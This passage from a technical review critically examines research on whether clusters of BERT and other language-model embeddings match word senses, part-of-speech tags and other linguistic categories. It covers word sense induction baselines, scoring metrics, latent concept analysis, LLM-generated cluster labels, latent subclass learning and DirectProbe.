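| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the correlation over all pairs is 0.69. But related senses are almost as close in BERT's vectors as two uses of the same sense. Nair and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked students to arrange the senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. The distances between BERT's sense centroids had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the students' arrangements, and unrelated meanings were further apart than related ones. If BERT represents relatedness as a matter of degree, a clustering algorithm that puts occurrences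 into separate groups will separate homonyms more easily than related senses.

Haber and Poesio tested this with Ward's method, letting a distance threshold determine the number of clusters. Three kinds of shift clustered consistently well: food and event ("lunch"), animal and meat ("chicken"), and process and result ("construction"). The shift from a drink to its container, as when "the beer" means the glass, consistently produced wrong groups. For "newspaper", the organisation and the physical object formed separate clusters, but the sentences about the newspaper's content were split between them. For "magazine", the unrelated meaning of a storage place separated clearly from the three related senses.

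The overall scores are less convincing than these patterns. The nouns have three senses on average, so a typical noun has only six sentences. Randomly dividing six such sentences into three pairs gives an average NMI of about 0.5, and randomly dividing them into four clusters gives about 0.6. Haber and Poesio report an NMI of 0.60 with 3.5 clusters per noun and 0.75 with 4.2 clusters. The lower score is close to chance, and the higher one is moderately above it. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best results. Agreement among several nouns of the same type is better evidence, though there are only two to four nouns of each type.

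### Word sense induction in ordinary text

Word sense induction, the task of grouping a word's occurrences by meaning, long predates BERT. It is useful where no dictionary or labelled corpus exists, and for studying how words change meaning. It requires sense labels only to evaluate the result.

Liétard and colleagues clustered the occurrences of 1,560 nouns that appear at least ten times in SemCor, about 53,000 occurrences in total. They averaged four layers of BERT-large to represent each occurrence and clustered each noun separately. Agglomerative clustering reached a BCubed F1 of 0.77, and k-means reached 0.61. K-means used the same number of clusters for every noun, three in the best setting and never fewer than two, so it had to split even nouns with a single sense. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether k-means scored lower because the vectors don't form round groups of similar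 size.

The agglomerative method hardly detected which nouns were ambiguous, as the number of clusters had a correlation of only 0.04 with the number of senses. Liétard and colleagues added a second step. They averaged the vectors in each cluster and then clustered these averages across all nouns, so that one sense of "trial" could join "test". They then merged any clusters of the same noun that fell into the same larger group. BCubed F1 rose to 0.80 and the correlation to 0.46. Other words therefore seem to help locate the boundaries between a noun's senses.

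The scores of 0.77 and 0.80 are hard to judge because Liétard and colleagues don't report the score for a baseline that puts all occurrences of each noun in a single cluster. Mosolova and colleagues centred their study on this baseline.

Mosolova and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks contain too many ambiguous words. The words in SemEval-2010, one of these benchmarks, have 3.79 senses on average. Testing a system only on such words doesn't show whether it can recognize a word with just one sense. They instead drew random verbs, nouns and adjectives that occur at least twice in SemCor, and kept all their occurrences. Their development set has 1,271 words and 15,308 occurrences, about 12 per word, with an average of 1.94 senses per word. Verbs are the most ambiguous, with an average of 2.39 senses.

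They clustered BERT's vectors in two ways. One was agglomerative clustering, with the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette. The other was X-means, a variant of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself. They also tested PolyLM, a language model that learns several vectors for each word, one per potential sense, and computes which of them fits the context. Finally, they gave all sentences with a word to a chat model and asked it to sort them by sense. The results are BCubed F1 scores in per cent, averaged so that frequent words count more:

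| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| PolyLM-large | 68.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large, agglomerative | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large, X-means | 63.2 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.7 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| One cluster per occurrence | 25.5 | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

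Overall, no method beat the baseline of one cluster per word. On verbs, BERT-large with agglomerative clustering roughly matched the baseline (65.8 against 65.7), while PolyLM-large and Llama scored about 3 points above it. On adjectives, every method scored at least 4 points below it.

The BERT figures are slightly inflated because Mosolova and colleagues tried every layer and reported the one that best matched the labels. For adjectives, X-means did best on layer 3 of 24, where context has not yet separated a word's occurrences much. Perhaps it did best there because it split fewer words into multiple clusters.

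The chat models' results are out of date, since both models are from 2024. Some of their errors also had little to do with meaning. The Llama models, for instance, tended to stray from the task after about 300 sentences. Newer models may do considerably better when prompted, but that wouldn't show how their vectors are arranged.

### How the choice of score changes the result

One cluster per word loses to PolyLM-large if one uses NMI instead of BCubed F1:

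| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 14.0 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| PolyLM-large | 28.9 | 29.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 |
| One cluster per occurrence | 26.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 | 20.7 |

A single cluster contains no information about the senses of an ambiguous word, so its NMI for that word is 0. The baseline's 28.1 presumably comes from words that have only one sense in the sample, which a single cluster matches perfectly. PolyLM-large loses points whenever it splits such a word, which would explain its lower score on adjectives. But it gains more points on ambiguous nouns and verbs.

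This doesn't settle the matter in PolyLM's favour, because NMI isn't corrected for chance and is strongly biased towards many clusters when a word has only a dozen occurrences. On verbs, giving every occurrence its own cluster scores 26.9, almost twice the score for one cluster per word and only 2 points below PolyLM-large. ARI or AMI would remove this advantage, but Mosolova and colleagues report neither. They also give no NMI for the clusters of BERT vectors, so we can't tell whether those would also beat the baseline on this measure.

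On the older benchmarks too, whether a system beats the baseline of one cluster per word depends on the score. On SemEval-2010, PolyLM-large had a BCubed F1 of 49.2, far below the baseline's 64.1, but its V-measure was 43.6, compared with 0 for the baseline. On SemEval-2013, where an occurrence can have several senses to different degrees, PolyLM-large beat the baseline even on an adapted BCubed F1, by 66.7 to 61.2. That benchmark has about 93 occurrences per word, which gives systems more data to cluster and makes a single cluster less likely to be correct.

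### More sentences, and help from a dictionary

Mosolova and colleagues improved the clusters without changing BERT's vectors by adding unlabelled sentences from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. They clustered these together with the SemCor sentences and scored only the SemCor ones. With up to 10 extra sentences per word, BCubed F1 rose from 71.1 to 72.6. With up to 150, it reached 73.6, the same score as putting all of a word's occurrences in one cluster. Sentences written by GPT-4o helped less. About 46,000 of them gave 72.4, slightly below the score with 11,000 Wikibooks sentences.

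The gain suggests that some of the original shortfall was due to a lack of data. A few vectors that lie far apart can look unrelated until further occurrences fill the space between them. The layer was again chosen by its match with the labels, however, so the tie needed checking on new words. Mosolova and colleagues did this with a separate test set of 1,287 words, keeping the layer fixed:

| Method | BCubed F1 on the test set |
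|---|---|
| BERT-large with help from Wiktionary | 76.0 |
| One cluster per word | 74.4 |
| BERT-large with unlabelled sentences | 74.0 |
| PolyLM-large | 72.7 |

The version with unlabelled sentences now beat PolyLM-large but scored 0.4 points below the baseline. The paper gives no significance test for this gap, so it is best to treat that version and the baseline as equal.

Only the version that used Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, was clearly ahead. Mosolova and colleagues trained BERT further so that example sentences for the same dictionary sense received similar vectors. They also added these examples to the clustering, forced those with the same sense into one cluster, and set the number of clusters to the number of senses in the dictionary. Because this version relied on sense labels, its result of 76.0 is not evidence of what BERT's vectors contain without them,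 though it is useful for languages with a large Wiktionary.

Part of the difficulty in these experiments is knowing how many senses to look for. With unchanged BERT-large vectors, 150 extra sentences and the forced groups, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette gave 73.3 on the development set. Taking the number from Wiktionary gave 74.4, even though Wiktionary and WordNet often divide a word differently.

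### Why one cluster per word is hard to beat

The most obvious reason is that most words are used in one sense most of the time. If nine of a word's ten occurrences share a sense, putting all ten in a single cluster gives a BCubed F1 of 0.90, so separating the senses perfectly adds only 0.10. Splitting the occurrences into two groups of five lowers the score to 0.67. When the evidence for a split is weak, it is therefore safer to keep all of such a word's occurrences in one cluster.

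The agglomerative method could not keep a word in one cluster, because the silhouette requires at least two. It therefore split every word with three or more occurrences, whether the word had several senses or not. X-means can keep a word in one cluster, and on nouns it scored 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the agglomerative method and 75.2 for the baseline. Much of the agglomerative method's deficit on nouns may come from the rule for choosing the number of clusters. On verbs, which have more senses, X-means did worse.

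Rare senses are hard to cluster even when the algorithm can choose the number of clusters. A clustering algorithm cannot distinguish a single occurrence of a rare sense from a common sense used in an unusual sentence. A classifier can use one labelled example to recognise the next occurrence, but an unsupervised method needs several occurrences to form a cluster.

The sense inventory also introduces errors. WordNet has one sense of "watch" for looking attentively and another for following with the eyes or the mind. Wiedemann and colleagues report that their classifier confused the two, and note that people also find such verb senses hard to distinguish. If BERT puts both in one cluster, this is scored as a failure, though it would be a success under a coarser dictionary. Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge that their sample corrects sense frequencies but not this dependence on WordNet.

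Finally, the distances reflect more than the sense of the word. BERT also mixes in information from the surrounding text that is irrelevant to the word's meaning, as Coenen and colleagues confirmed in an experiment with joined sentences. This can increase the distance between two occurrences with the same sense.

For all these reasons, the failure to beat one cluster per word does not show that senses are absent from the vectors, and the results with labels directly contradict that reading. The centroid classifier of Coenen and colleagues had an F1 of 71.1 and beat its baseline by 6.3 points, while the clusters of Mosolova and colleagues had a BCubed F1 of 71.1 and fell 2.5 points short of their baseline. The matching scores are a coincidence, since they measure different things, and the models differ in size. But the two baselines are similar, because both ignore the context of an occurrence,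 and BERT's vectors improve on such a baseline only with labelled examples.

Still, the failure can't be explained away completely. If WordNet's senses were the main groups among a word's vectors, clustering should have shown this for verbs, which have the most senses and the weakest baseline. But clustering BERT-large's vectors brought no real gain for verbs. There is therefore little evidence that the vectors group mainly by fine-grained sense, even though those senses can be decoded from them.

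Homonyms may be different, judging by the human similarity ratings and by examples like "magazine". But WordNet does not mark which senses are related, so Nair and colleagues had to classify the sense pairs for their 32 words by hand. Mosolova and colleagues don't score homonyms separately, so their average could be low even if clustering succeeds on words like "bank", because it fails on many words like "watch".

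## Clustering first and naming the clusters afterwards

The studies described so far started from a category and checked whether clusters matched it. In an exploratory design, researchers first divide the vectors into hundreds of small clusters and then look for a category that fits each one. This can reveal groupings that nobody thought to test. But because researchers pick the category after seeing the cluster, a match is weaker evidence than in the earlier studies.

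The best-known version is latent concept analysis, which Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They define a "concept" as any group of words that people find meaningful, whether the words share a topic, a grammatical role or a few letters. In one example, BERT's vectors for decimal numbers formed two neighbouring clusters, one for percentages ("9.6 percent") and one for sums of money ("9.6 billion Euros"). Part-of-speech tags put all these numbers in one category, so a study that started from the tags would have missed the difference.

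### The procedure and the search for matches

Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news text, about 5 million tokens. Ward's method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 tokens, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. Then they divided the vectors of each BERT-base layer into 1,000 clusters.

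In a follow-up, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) tried values from 200 to 1,600 clusters and settled on 1,000 as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. They report that the silhouette score was highest with only 10 clusters, so the vectors gave little support for that number. The small clusters may therefore be slices of larger groups, without clear gaps between them.

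Both studies count a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its words belong to it. (The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print divides by the size of the category instead of the cluster. A cluster would then have to contain 90% of all nouns to match "noun", so this is probably a slip.) They searched several inventories:

- part-of-speech tags, semantic tags and two sets of syntactic tags
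- the broad word classes of WordNet, and LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into themes such as religion or the body
- capitalisation, suffixes and other shared letter strings, and position at the start or end of a sentence

Dalvi and colleagues found that 30% of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a type of capitalisation. No other set of labels matched more than 10% of the clusters.

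Sajjad and colleagues applied the method, which they call ConceptX, to seven models and averaged the results over the layers. They also repeated the search after merging fine tags into coarser ones, for instance all verb forms into "verb". These are the percentages of clusters with a match:

| Model | Any category | Any category, coarse tags | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
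| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 |

About half of the clusters matched in the five English models, and more in the two multilingual ones. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. However, multilingual models split English words into more pieces, and many of their clusters simply group words that share a letter string. Up to 48% of the clusters matched such a string. A high overall match can therefore mean that a model's vectors follow spelling more closely.

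### From letters to grammar

In the lower layers, many clusters contain words that share letters, such as "ace". In higher layers, these clusters become rarer, and more clusters match part-of-speech, semantic and syntactic tags. In most of the models, the matches with tags peak in the upper-middle layers and decline towards the output.

The trend across layers partly reflects how the labels were made, so it is not simply a move from form to meaning. WordNet and LIWC group words by meaning, yet their matches were also most common in the lower layers. Sajjad and colleagues explain that these two inventories give a word the same label in every sentence. Such labels fit best at layer 0, before context has changed the vectors, while labels that depend on context fit better in higher layers.

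Capitalisation seems to be an exception among surface properties, because its matches increase towards the upper layers. Over 98% of the clusters that matched it consisted of names, so these clusters may well have formed because the words are names rather than because they are capitalised.

The news text had no human annotation, so the tags came from classifiers built on BERT. These classifiers were about 95% to 97% accurate on standard test data. If their mistakes reflect the same similarities as BERT's clusters, the clusters will appear to match the true categories slightly better than they do.

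### Alignment and coverage

The share of matching clusters says nothing about how many categories they represent. If 300 clusters match "noun" and none matches anything else, the share is 30%, but the clustering has found only one category. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, therefore report two numbers:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\text{clusters with at least a share }\theta\text{ of their words in one category}}{\text{all clusters}}$$

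$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{categories that at least one cluster matches}}{\text{all categories}}$$

They set $\theta$ to 95%, used 600 clusters and counted only clusters with more than five different words. Without this minimum, putting each token in its own cluster would score 100% on both measures, as it does on purity. The threshold is so high that clustering A from the ten-sentence example would score 0 on both, because each of its two clusters contains a mistake.

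Hawasly and colleagues used these measures to compare clustering algorithms. They first fine-tuned BERT, which means that they trained it further, on labelled part-of-speech data. These are the results for its last layer:

| Algorithm | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative (Ward) | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

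K-means needed about 14 GB of memory for the larger sample, while the agglomerative method needed 450 GB for the smaller one. On equal data, k-means had higher alignment, even though the agglomerative method produced more small clusters, which match more easily. K-means also did better on semantic and syntactic tags.

The later paper *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original studies, is less positive about k-means. It warns that k-means clusters may be less coherent in meaning than hierarchical ones, and proposes learning a fixed set of typical vectors instead. Both views could be right, since a cluster can consist entirely of plural nouns and still have no common theme.

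Fine-tuning had already arranged BERT's vectors around the tags, so the alignment of 68% is not evidence of what BERT learns from plain text. Llama-2-7B, a decoder without such training, is more informative. At layer 20, k-means clusters of its vectors reached an alignment of 27.5% and a coverage of 55.6%. When Hawasly and colleagues removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, coverage fell to 28.9%. They attribute the drop to the sample being half the size. But the filter also removes very common words like "the", and some tags consist almost entirely of such words. A random half of the data would have made a fairer comparison.

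### Names from people and from language models

No inventory contains every possible category, so Dalvi and colleagues also asked people to name clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from BERT's last layer, along with example sentences, and decided whether each cluster was meaningful. They accepted 243 (87%) and used 174 different labels, 152 of them semantic. Some labels were as specific as "ice hockey".

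The study doesn't mention any decoys, so we don't know how many random groups of words the annotators would have accepted. The reported agreement (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares each annotator with the final consolidated answers, which depend on the annotators' own answers. It doesn't measure how often two annotators agreed with each other, and it covers only whether a cluster was meaningful, not what to call it.

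*ConceptX* (2022) describes a platform that combines this kind of annotation with automatic labels. Researchers have since used language models for much of the naming. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, had ChatGPT name clusters and released 39,000 annotated ones. They found ChatGPT's labels accurate and richer in meaning than human ones. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a user study of 500 clusters.

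A rich label may not correctly explain why words cluster together. For a cluster containing "contract", "fever", "silence" and "window", a language model could produce the label "things that can break". The label fits all four words, but it probably has nothing to do with why their vectors are close. People also come up with such labels, but a language model does so faster and rarely fails to produce one.

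*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) treats such names more cautiously, only as "hypotheses for inspection". A language model labels each cluster from its frequent tokens, a few sentences and the words predicted next. These labels are not used to find the clusters or compute the discovery scores, but they do affect later summaries of how many concepts are semantic or syntactic, so those results depend on the labelling model.

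### A test with decoys

An informal online experiment from 2026 included decoys, which the annotation study lacked. The experiment used k-means to group vectors from layer 20 of the decoder Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials per setting, a language model acting as judge was given two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token highlighted. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the real cluster, so guessing would be right half the time.

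The judge was right about 97% of the time, but only about 79% of the time when the same test used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

This comparison favours the clusters, as the author points out. With 64 clusters, the 20 snippets closest to the centre come from about 161,000 candidates, so they are the most typical 0.01%. An autoencoder feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets include many weak examples. A fair test would draw the same proportion of examples from both, or sample at random from the whole cluster.

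The decoys were also easy to spot. They came from 20 different clusters, so the judge only had to notice which set was more uniform. If the highlighted word is "in" in all 20 real snippets, the judge can succeed without recognising any category beyond the word itself. Better decoys would contain the same words, or at least the same part of speech. The test does show that the centres of these clusters are coherent, which 87% approval without decoys can't show, but it doesn't show whether any particular name is right, because the judge didn't have to name the cluster. The author also replaced activations with cluster centres to see whether the model's output changed, which is a different kind of evidence.

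The experiment dates from May 2026 or later, since its write-up cites *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) as the closest earlier work. Its author knew of no previous research that used clustering to find features in large language models, but Hawasly and colleagues had clustered Llama-2's vectors in 2024. The experiment covers one layer of one model and relies on a single judge.

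### How many matches could be chance

Searching more inventories gives a meaningless cluster more opportunities to match something. If its chance of matching is $q$ for each of $m$ independent inventories, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With $q$ = 1% and ten inventories, about 96 out of 1,000 meaningless clusters would match something, compared with about 10 for a single inventory.

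Sajjad and colleagues searched very widely for categories that matched their clusters. The four tag sets and WordNet alone contain more than 1,400 categories. The letter strings don't come from a fixed list, because the method picks whichever string fits a cluster best. For clusters without a match, they also tried combinations of part-of-speech tags, and 48 tags can form 17,296 sets of three.

Even so, chance alone cannot explain why about half of the clusters matched. If half of all words are nouns, ten words drawn at random have a 1% chance of being at least 90% nouns, and 25 words have a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The clusters of Sajjad and colleagues contain at least 25 different words on average. Rare categories add almost nothing to the probability of a chance match, since a random group is very unlikely to consist mostly of words from one of them.

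The risk is much greater for small clusters. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster with only "good" and "great", which counts as a match for "adjective". The risk is also greater for clusters that repeat a few words. If a cluster of twenty tokens contains only two words, ten times each, and each word is always a noun or always a verb, the chance that all twenty tokens are nouns is 25%.

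Merging tags also raises the risk of chance matches. If three tags each cover 20% of the words, a random group of ten has about a 1 in 79,000 chance of matching one of them. If the three are merged into one tag covering 60%, the chance is 1 in 22. Sajjad and colleagues take the higher match with coarse tags as a sign that models often learn a coarser hierarchy. They may be right, but merging tags can add matches but never remove them, so the increase needs to be compared with what chance would produce.

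These calculations miss a bigger problem, which is that clusters are never random groups. Almost any method of grouping vectors will put words together that are alike in some way, and the inventories cover most of the ways words can be alike. A cluster with "kindness", "darkness" and "happiness" matches a suffix, a letter string and a part of speech. The match is real, but it doesn't show which property brought the words together. In BERT's last layer, the ten inventories that Dalvi and colleagues list produced 886 matches for 1,000 clusters, and many of these are probably the same clusters counted more than once.

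Shuffling word occurrences among the clusters and repeating the entire search, including any merged tags and combinations, would show how many matches arise by chance. Occurrences of the same word that shared a cluster should stay together in the shuffle, so that the shuffled clusters contain as much repetition as the originals. Sajjad and colleagues report no such baseline. Separating the effects of spelling and grammar would require a different comparison, with groups formed from spelling alone.

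A researcher could test the names on held-out words by splitting each cluster's words into two halves, choosing a name based on one half and checking it on the other. The two halves must not share any words, or a name could pass just because the same words appear in both. Even if the search covered many categories, only the chosen one is checked on the second half, so a name that fit the first half by luck will usually fail. If a language model chooses the names, a separate judge could use each name to try to pick out the held-out words from words in neighbouring clusters. The name "things that can break" would probably fail this test.

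Researchers should also fix the threshold and the minimum cluster size in advance, as they should the number of clusters. The 90% and 95% thresholds in these studies are reasonable, and Hawasly and colleagues found the same patterns at other values. But a fixed percentage is easier to reach for common categories than for rare ones. A cluster with 90% nouns is unremarkable if 80% of the sample are nouns, but a cluster with 60% chemical terms would be striking because such terms are rare, and it would still count as unmatched. A threshold based on how often shuffled clusters reach the same share would account for how common each category is.

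### New categories or noise?

The share of clusters that matched nothing in the inventories ranged from 28% in XLM-R to 56% in XLNet. Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of unmatched cluster in BERT. Some combine known categories, such as several verb forms or singular and plural words for food and plants. Others, such as a group of compound words, share a clear property that the inventories lack. The rest made no sense to the annotators.

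The combinations seem to be the largest group identifiable from the evidence. Using coarse tags alone raises the match for cased BERT from 47% to 62%, though some of that increase may be due to chance. These clusters show that cluster boundaries often differ from the boundaries between fine tags, but the clusters are neither noise nor new categories.

Whole sentences show even more mixing. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, studied 6,507 sentences without choosing categories beforehand. They used PCA rather than a clustering algorithm, applying it to the vectors of two tokens: a special one that BERT adds to the input and the grammatical head of the sentence, usually its main verb. Then they read the sentences at both ends of the five main directions.

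In layer 11, the strongest direction for the sentence head correlated with sentence length at 0.57, and technical instructions and recipes lay at one end. One end of the next direction held short sentences like "She sighs.", sentences that break off, and headings. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that such groups depend on several features at once and show little sign of principled semantic properties. They inspected the sentences by hand and only at the extremes, so clearer groups could exist in between. But they also report the directions for which they found no pattern, which makes it less likely that they imposed names on meaningless groups.

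A researcher can test whether a cluster is a new category or noise by clustering a second sample with different words. If the category is real, a similar group should appear, and the name chosen for the first group should fit it. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis on another sample and with 600 clusters, and the trends across layers stayed much the same, but they don't report whether individual unmatched clusters reappeared. Until someone tests this, an unmatched cluster is only a suggestion for what to study next, as is a cluster supported only by a name that a person or a language model gave it.

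## Designs that use some labels but do not train an ordinary probe

Pure clustering gives a researcher little control over which groups appear, while a supervised probe can only test for categories that someone has already defined. Two methods fall between these approaches. Latent subclass learning uses coarse labels to guide the grouping, without specifying the finer groups in advance. DirectProbe uses all the fine labels, but examines how the labelled vectors are arranged instead of training a probe on them.

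### Latent subclass learning

Michael and colleagues train a classifier on a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place or organisation, but also a date or a quantity). An ordinary logistic classifier computes one score for each phrase. Theirs computes $N$ scores, one per subclass, and combines them:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{w_i\cdot x}}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{w_i\cdot x}}$$

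The phrase joins the subclass with the highest score. With three subclasses and scores of 2, 0 and −1, the sum of the exponentials is 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 0.90 and the phrase joins subclass 1. If the scores were 0, 2 and −1, the probability would be the same but the phrase would join subclass 2. The classifier cannot learn from the labels which subclass is right, because every entity has the same label, "yes".

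Nothing in this formula prevents the classifier from putting all entities in one subclass, so the training loss has two more terms:

$$L=L_{\text{yes/no}}+\alpha\,\big(\log N-H(\bar c)\big)+\beta\,\overline{H(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the list of subclass probabilities for one phrase, $\bar c$ is its average over a batch of phrases, and $H$ is entropy. The $\alpha$ term rewards even use of the subclasses, and the $\beta$ term rewards a confident choice for each phrase. In the main experiments $N$ was 32 and both weights were 1.5.

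For named entities in BERT-large, the two terms together raised the effective number of subclasses (the perplexity of their sizes) from 2.9 to 7.0, compared with 9.7 for the annotated types. BCubed F1 against those types rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Putting every entity in a single cluster scores 0.23, and a classifier trained on the fine labels scores 0.87. Michael and colleagues used F1 against the fine labels on two of the tasks to choose the weights, so those labels had a small influence on the method.

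The classifier learns weights for the language model's layers, a way to pool the tokens of a phrase, and a hidden layer on top, while the language model itself stays fixed. Like deep clustering, the method therefore finds groups in a learned space rather than among the original vectors.

### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

The other main tasks ask whether a stretch of text is a grammatical phrase, whether two words are directly linked in the sentence's syntax, and whether a phrase fills a role of a given verb, such as who acts or what is affected. These are the BCubed F1 scores against the fine labels, with effective numbers of groups in the last two columns:

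| Task | BERT-large, layer 0 | ELMo | BERT-large | Subclasses, BERT-large | Annotated categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Syntactic links | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

On phrase types and semantic roles, contextual embeddings get about the same BCubed F1 as static ones. This is partly due to the weakness of BCubed F1 described earlier. The layer-0 classifier used few subclasses (an effective 1.5 for phrase types and 2.8 for semantic roles), which raised its recall to 0.80 and 0.39, compared with 0.34 and 0.17 for BERT-large. Michael and colleagues therefore also measured how often two fine labels share a subclass relative to chance. By that measure, the layer-0 subclasses contained almost no information about the labels.

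The models differed on individual categories. ELMo's subclasses matched the category "person" with an F1 of 0.81. BERT-large scored 0.48 and mixed people with countries and nationalities, but it did better on dates, scoring 0.70 to ELMo's 0.38. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have trouble with people because it splits rare names into pieces.

Events, laws and languages scored 0.03 or less in both models. Michael and colleagues think these types may require more knowledge of the world. But these types are probably also rare in the corpus, and the loss rewards subclasses of equal size, so a rare type is unlikely to get its own.

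Some subclasses differ from the annotation. Annotators separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped small numbers with ordinals and separated them from larger numbers, with the boundary at about seven. The models also split the main semantic roles into many parts. For the role that usually marks the one who acts, BERT-large had a precision of 0.52 but a recall of only 0.17. An ordinary probe trained on the existing labels could not have revealed this division, which may well be sensible because the annotation scheme gives these roles a somewhat different meaning for each verb.

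### How much the coarse task decides

One comparison in the paper's appendix keeps the same fine labels for syntactic links but changes the coarse task from directed to undirected links. Presumably, the classifier then has to recognise that two words are linked but not which one depends on the other. With multilingual BERT, the effective number of subclasses rose from 9.4 to 20.3 and F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.21, while BERT-base's F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.25. Multilingual BERT matched the fine labels best of the five contextual models on directed links but did worse than BERT-base on undirected ones. So a small change in the coarse task can change both the subclasses and the ranking of the models.

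The choice of negative examples can also affect the subclasses. In the learned space, the region that the classifier labels negative is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If people and dates lie on opposite sides of ordinary noun phrases, the classifier needs at least two subclasses to separate both from those phrases. With verbs as the negative examples, one subclass might be enough. A good test would keep the same entities, replace the negatives, and compute the ARI between the two sets of subclasses.

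Another problem is that the terms that spread phrases over subclasses do not ensure that the subclasses reflect the data. When $\alpha=\beta$, these terms maximise the mutual information between the vectors and the subclasses. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) explains that if a model can assign each point freely, any confident division into equal parts maximises mutual information, wherever the points lie. In its example, the resulting clusters did not follow the three clouds that the points formed. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) proposes objectives that take the geometry of the data into account.

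Latent subclass learning has less freedom because it computes the subclass from the vector, so very similar phrases usually end up together. But it could still divide a uniform cloud of vectors into equal parts. The coreference task asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Its annotation has only one positive category, yet the contextual models divided that category into an effective 14 to 16 subclasses. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign of fine-grained structure. Static BERT vectors produced only 1.6 subclasses, so the method doesn't automatically split the category, but the number of subclasses alone doesn't show that they are meaningful.

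An experiment on images suggests that a network trained on coarse labels can learn categories the labels do not define. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) independently developed the same kind of classifier. They divided ten kinds of image into two arbitrary groups, each a mixture of animals and vehicles, and trained a network only on the group labels, with five subclasses per group. The subclasses matched the ten kinds for 64.6% of the images, compared with 20% for guessing within the right group. Without an extra term that encouraged the network to use all subclasses, the figure was 39.3%. However, they trained the whole network and gave it the correct number of subclasses, so the result is weak evidence about what a fixed language model already encodes.

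The coarse task therefore influences the subclasses but does not fully determine them. ELMo's "person" subclass is good evidence that personhood stands out among the features that help to recognise named entities, but weaker evidence that clustering ELMo's original vectors would put people in a group of their own.

### DirectProbe

In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained the same probe ten times on the same embeddings and found that its accuracy varied by up to 8 percentage points. The best type of classifier also differed between sets of embeddings. They therefore wanted to describe the arrangement of embeddings that makes classification easy or hard, without committing to any one classifier.

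Their algorithm begins with each labelled vector as its own group. It finds the two groups with the same label whose centres are closest and tries to merge them. It keeps the merger only if the convex hull of the new group does not overlap with that of any group with a different label. (In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.) To test whether two groups overlap, it checks whether a flat boundary can completely separate them. If the new group does overlap with another, the algorithm rules out that merger and tries the next closest pair. It stops when no more mergers are possible.

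Suppose the occurrences of "bank" that refer to a river lie on a line at 1, 2 and 9, and those that refer to money lie at 5 and 6. The algorithm merges 1 with 2 and 5 with 6. It cannot add 9 to the first group, because that group would then span the money occurrences. It therefore ends with three groups for two meanings, which shows that no single cut separates the two meanings.

If each vector gets a second coordinate, 0 for river and 0.01 for money, the river occurrences can merge because their hull passes just below the money group. The algorithm then finds one group per meaning, although the points have hardly moved. Zhou and Srikumar therefore also measure the smallest distance between the hulls of groups with different labels, which is only 0.01 here.

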